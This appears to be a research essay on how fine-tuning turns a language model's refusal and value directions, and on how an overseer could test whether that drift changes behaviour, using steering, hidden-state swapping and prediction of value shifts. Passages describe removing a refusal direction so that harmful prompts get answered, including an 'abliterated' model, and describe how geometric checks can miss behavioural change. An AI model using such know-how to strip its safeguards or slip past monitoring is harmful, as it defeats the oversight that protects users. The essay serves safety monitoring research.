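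| Features selected from | Cosine with the true refusal direction | Share of answers to harmful prompts still safe after removing the direction | Share of harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Below 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |

The features that control refusal in the chat model were thus already in the base model's dictionary, but they responded less to harmful prompts there. Some of the difference in control may come from the better match to the refusal direction (0.51 against 0.34). The prompts also ended in different tokens, a newline in the base model and a template marker in the chat model, which could affect the choice of features. If the general argument is right, training can turn a concept direction by making the model use other existing features, without changing what any feature means.

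### Predicting value changes before training

The best evidence that geometry is linked to behaviour comes from studies that used hidden states to make a prediction and then checked it. Nghiem and colleagues did this for misaligned answers with their trait-space monitor, and Du and colleagues preserved more of a model's safety by keeping its refusal direction fixed. Two other studies cover a much wider range of values.

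In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked how training a model on one value changes its commitment to other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using preference optimisation in one set of runs and supervised fine-tuning in another.

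To measure behaviour, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and had a language model score each choice. If a is a model's average score on some value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

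The researchers made their predictions using only the models from before this training. For each value, they computed a vector by subtracting the mean hidden state for responses that oppose the value from the mean for responses that support it. They predicted that training on one value would raise another more if the cosine between their vectors was higher. The average rank correlation between these cosines and G was 0.45. It was 0.05 when they compared embeddings of the values' written descriptions instead.

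Predictions based on cosine similarity could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because the cosine between two values is the same in both directions, but the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty may strengthen humility more than training on humility strengthens honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is well below that limit, but it is useful for deciding which values to test after a round of training.

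A second experiment used 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B, each trained on a different set of six values. It tested whether each model returned to behaving as trained after text that violated its values was inserted into the conversation. Models whose six values had similar vectors were more likely to do so, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured with description embeddings instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

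These cosines compare different values within one model, so they need no alignment, but they don't measure whether any one vector has moved between checkpoints. The result shows that the arrangement of value vectors carries information about behaviour, which is a reason to track that arrangement as well as each vector's position.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 analysis of Olmo 3 7B, starts from the training data instead. The researchers gave the model 43,960 questions at five stages of training. Each question involved a choice between two of 265 values, and a statistical model turned the results into a score for each value. The scores changed most during the final round of supervised fine-tuning and during preference optimisation. Scores for safety-related values rose in that round of fine-tuning and fell during preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning had little effect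 on the scores.

They then tried to predict the changes from the data. For preference optimisation, they subtracted the hidden state of each rejected answer from that of the preferred one. For supervised fine-tuning, they subtracted the hidden state of the model's own answer from that of the answer in the dataset. They averaged these differences over the dataset, projected the average onto a vector for each value, and predicted that the values with the largest projections would rise most.

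The predictions mostly correlated positively with the actual changes. Hidden states worked better than text embeddings for preference optimisation but worse for supervised fine-tuning. However, when the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on faulty code, some safety-related values fell. Text embeddings could not predict this from what looked like ordinary programming exercises, but the model's hidden states predicted it with moderate accuracy.

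Refusals complicate the result because, for some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answers that count as most supportive are usually refusals. A model that refuses more will therefore seem to gain many values at once, and a method that predicts only a general rise in refusals will seem to predict all of those gains. The researchers wrote new questions that avoided refusals, but changes in the values still partly followed the same pattern. They call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". A similar shared factor could also explain part of the correlation that Liu and colleagues found.

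The starting checkpoint can affect whether a prediction holds. In one harmlessness dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training on it would make Olmo safer. Olmo instead became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones it already wrote.

### Stances and the effects of instructions

A claim that a value concept has shifted should agree with direct measurements of what the model says. *Value Drifts* measured this by asking each checkpoint 550 political and moral questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampling five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of one of these positions between two checkpoints. The drift time is the fraction of training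 that passes before that average comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The researchers think later preference optimisation on standard datasets had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference optimisation did change the models' stances when they were trained on artificial data in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values.

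This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 analysis, where preference optimisation had a large effect. However, the two studies used different data and measured different things. A model can refuse less often without changing its position on immigration, so an overseer should choose a behavioural measure that matches the geometric claim.

Drift time can show whether a vector moved early enough to explain a change in stance. If a model's stance on immigration settles after 9% of training but its vector for "immigration" keeps turning until the end, the later turning can't explain the change. A neutral answer is ambiguous because the model may have become even-handed or learned to avoid the question.

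Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, measured how value phrases in an instruction change a model's output. Their method, TED ("thesaurus error detector"), builds a thesaurus in which two phrases are similar if they change the output in similar ways. It could record, for example, whether asking a model to "support the value of equality" has the same effect as asking it to "be aggressive".

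For each phrase w, they took a plain prompt x, such as a request for an article about cats, and let the model write an answer o_w to the same prompt with the phrase added. They then computed

e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

which is the direction in which to change the embedding of the plain prompt's first token so that the model becomes more likely to write o_w without the phrase. They averaged this over 100 prompts and compared phrases by cosine. Human annotators judged which phrases ought to have similar effects, and the researchers looked for clear disagreements between the annotators and the model.

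Asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text made the result more dishonest than a plain version 97% of the time. When the model edited texts to be "humorous", they became more demeaning every time. Of the surprising pairs that TED found for Llama 3's responses to instructions, 23% were confirmed in more than 90% of tests, compared with none of the pairs chosen from the human judgements alone.

TED's vectors come from gradients rather than hidden states, but they show that geometry can predict behaviour well when it describes how a phrase affects the output. The thesaurus could also be built at every checkpoint, without aligning the representation spaces. If "be honest" began to have nearly the same effect as "be polite", the overseer would see that the instruction's effect had changed. No published study appears to have tried this.

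A more speculative argument is that models learn how people use value words but not what the words mean. It comes from one person's long conversations with deployed chat models, in which some replies opened with "I have to be honest" when honesty wasn't in question. This person suggested that if developers describe rules that stem from cost or legal risk as "care" or "honesty", a model may learn to describe its decisions in value words without acquiring the values. This is a conjecture with no experimental support, but some of it is testable. An overseer could check whether adding "be honest" to a prompt makes the answers more accurate or only adds phrases about honesty.

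### Steering with the old and new directions

Steering experiments can test whether a turn in the harm direction changed a model's answers, which correlations can't show. The overseer can steer both checkpoints with the old direction d_0 and, separately, with the re-extracted direction d_k. Adding a direction should increase refusals, and removing its component from the hidden states should reduce them. Both directions need the same length, and several random directions should serve as controls, because Poppi and Lukas found that restraining movement along random directions could also protect a model's safety.

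If both directions work at the earlier checkpoint, the results at the later one have fairly clear readings.

| Result at the later checkpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the new direction works | The model now uses a different direction for the concept |
| Both work about equally well | The later layers respond to both, so the turn matters little |
| Only the old direction works | The re-extracted direction has picked up something else |
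| Neither works | The behaviour no longer depends on one direction at this layer |

A concept's direction can rotate a lot between checkpoints and still have nearly the same effect on behaviour. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score by taking the dot product of the hidden state with (0.8, 0.6). The old direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.4, 0.92), so their cosine is 0.4, an angle of 66 degrees. Adding the old direction to the hidden state raises the score by 0.8, and adding the new one raises it by 0.87.

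Existing studies cover parts of this design. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that a base model's refusal direction had limited effect in post-trained models. Galichin and colleagues compared their two sets of features only in the chat model. Han and Takahashi got a more encouraging result with a patch that takes directions v from the official model and edits the fine-tuned model's weights:

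W′ = W + λvvᵀW

With λ = 0.2, the patch amplifies the component of a layer's output along v by 20%. In the Llama 3.2 1B family, it raised the score for harmful requests by 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points lost to fine-tuning.

The patch helped Aegis-SFT-DPO most, raising its four-score average by 6.5 points even though its refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.18 with the official model's. It lowered the average of code-instruct, whose cosine was 0.41, by 2.0 points. A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that the old direction has stopped working. (The patch used a separate direction for each layer and a broader set of prompts than the cosine did, so the two don't concern exactly the same vectors.)

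### Swapping hidden states between checkpoints

Steering tests one direction at a time. To find out whether a change in behaviour comes from what the lower layers represent or from how the upper layers use it, the overseer can join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, as in Laubrock's hybrids. Suppose the checkpoints and their hybrids refuse a set of borderline requests at these invented rates:

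| | Earlier upper layers | Later upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lower layers | 80% | 75% |
| Later lower layers | 50% | 45% |

Training cut refusals by 35 points. Swapping the lower layers accounts for 30 of those points whichever upper layers are in place, so most of the change comes from the hidden states that the lower layers produce. In practice, the effects of the lower and upper layers may not simply add together.

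The overseer can then swap only the part of the hidden state that lies along the harm direction:

h′ = h_0 + ((h_k − h_0)·d̂_0) d̂_0

Here h_0 and h_k are the two checkpoints' hidden states for the same prompt, d̂_0 is the earlier checkpoint's harm direction scaled to length 1, and the earlier checkpoint's upper layers process h′. If refusals fall from 80% to about 50%, movement along the harm direction is enough to explain the lower layers' share of the change. If they stay near 80%, something else in the hidden state is responsible for that share. Nguyen and colleagues used a related technique, activation patching, to estimate how much each layer contributes to refusal. Repeating the swap layer by layer would show where a shift begins to affect refusals.

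If the researcher trains a map to connect the two halves, a technique called model stitching, a successful swap can make models that rely on different evidence look alike. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a stricter version. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first model's lower layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a real image. They fit the map on these noise images, with the second model's own responses as the target, and test the result on real images.

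If both models rely on the same features, the second model should respond to the noise as it does to the real image, and the map should still work. If the second model uses a feature that the first doesn't use, it will respond differently to the noise, and the map will learn the wrong responses. In experiments, this exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and random noise has no obvious equivalent in text.

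Checkpoints that share a lineage may not need a map, which avoids the problem. The overseer should still compare the hybrid's answers with those of the original checkpoints prompt by prompt, because two models with the same overall refusal rate can refuse different requests.

### Behaviour on new cases

Neither test shows whether the concept of harm has narrowed to physical injury. To find out, the overseer needs to predict how the checkpoints will respond to requests that weren't used to extract the direction. If the concept has narrowed, the later checkpoint should be more willing than the earlier one to help with fraud and humiliation, but not with assault. If the model has simply become less cautious, it should comply more in all three categories. Writing down the prediction before looking at the answers prevents the overseer from choosing whichever category happened to change.

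The test should use several wordings of the requests and include harmless requests on the same topics, so that a general change in refusals isn't mistaken for a change in one concept. It also helps to ask the model to classify cases as well as act on them, because a checkpoint may still label a humiliating message as harmful yet agree to write it. In that case, the concept has survived but its influence on the answers has weakened.

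The prediction also has to beat one based only on the number of training steps. If it doesn't, measuring the direction has added nothing.

### Four combinations of geometry and behaviour

The public models that Han and Takahashi compared include examples of three of the four possible combinations, but no clean example of the fourth, in which the direction turns and behaviour stays the same. The closest is code-instruct, with a cosine of 0.41 and an average loss of only 1.2 points, but it gained 12.6 points on harmless requests and lost 12.4 in general ability. Researchers have deliberately built such cases by shuffling a model's coordinates and adjusting its weights to match, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

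| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Direction turned | Aegis-SFT-DPO: cosine 0.18, with the score for harmful requests down 14.2 points. The turn may have contributed to the loss, but only steering or swapping could show that it did. | No clean case from ordinary training. Such a result would suggest that the coordinates had changed, or that the tests had missed a change in behaviour. |
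| Direction in place | Sushi-Coder: cosine 0.97, with all four scores down by 9 to 17 points. The cause lies outside the measured direction, perhaps in later layers or in a general loss of ability. | Abliterated Llama: cosine 1.00, with all four scores within 2 points. These tests give no sign of a change, although its maker had tried to remove its refusals. Other prompts or layers might still reveal one. |
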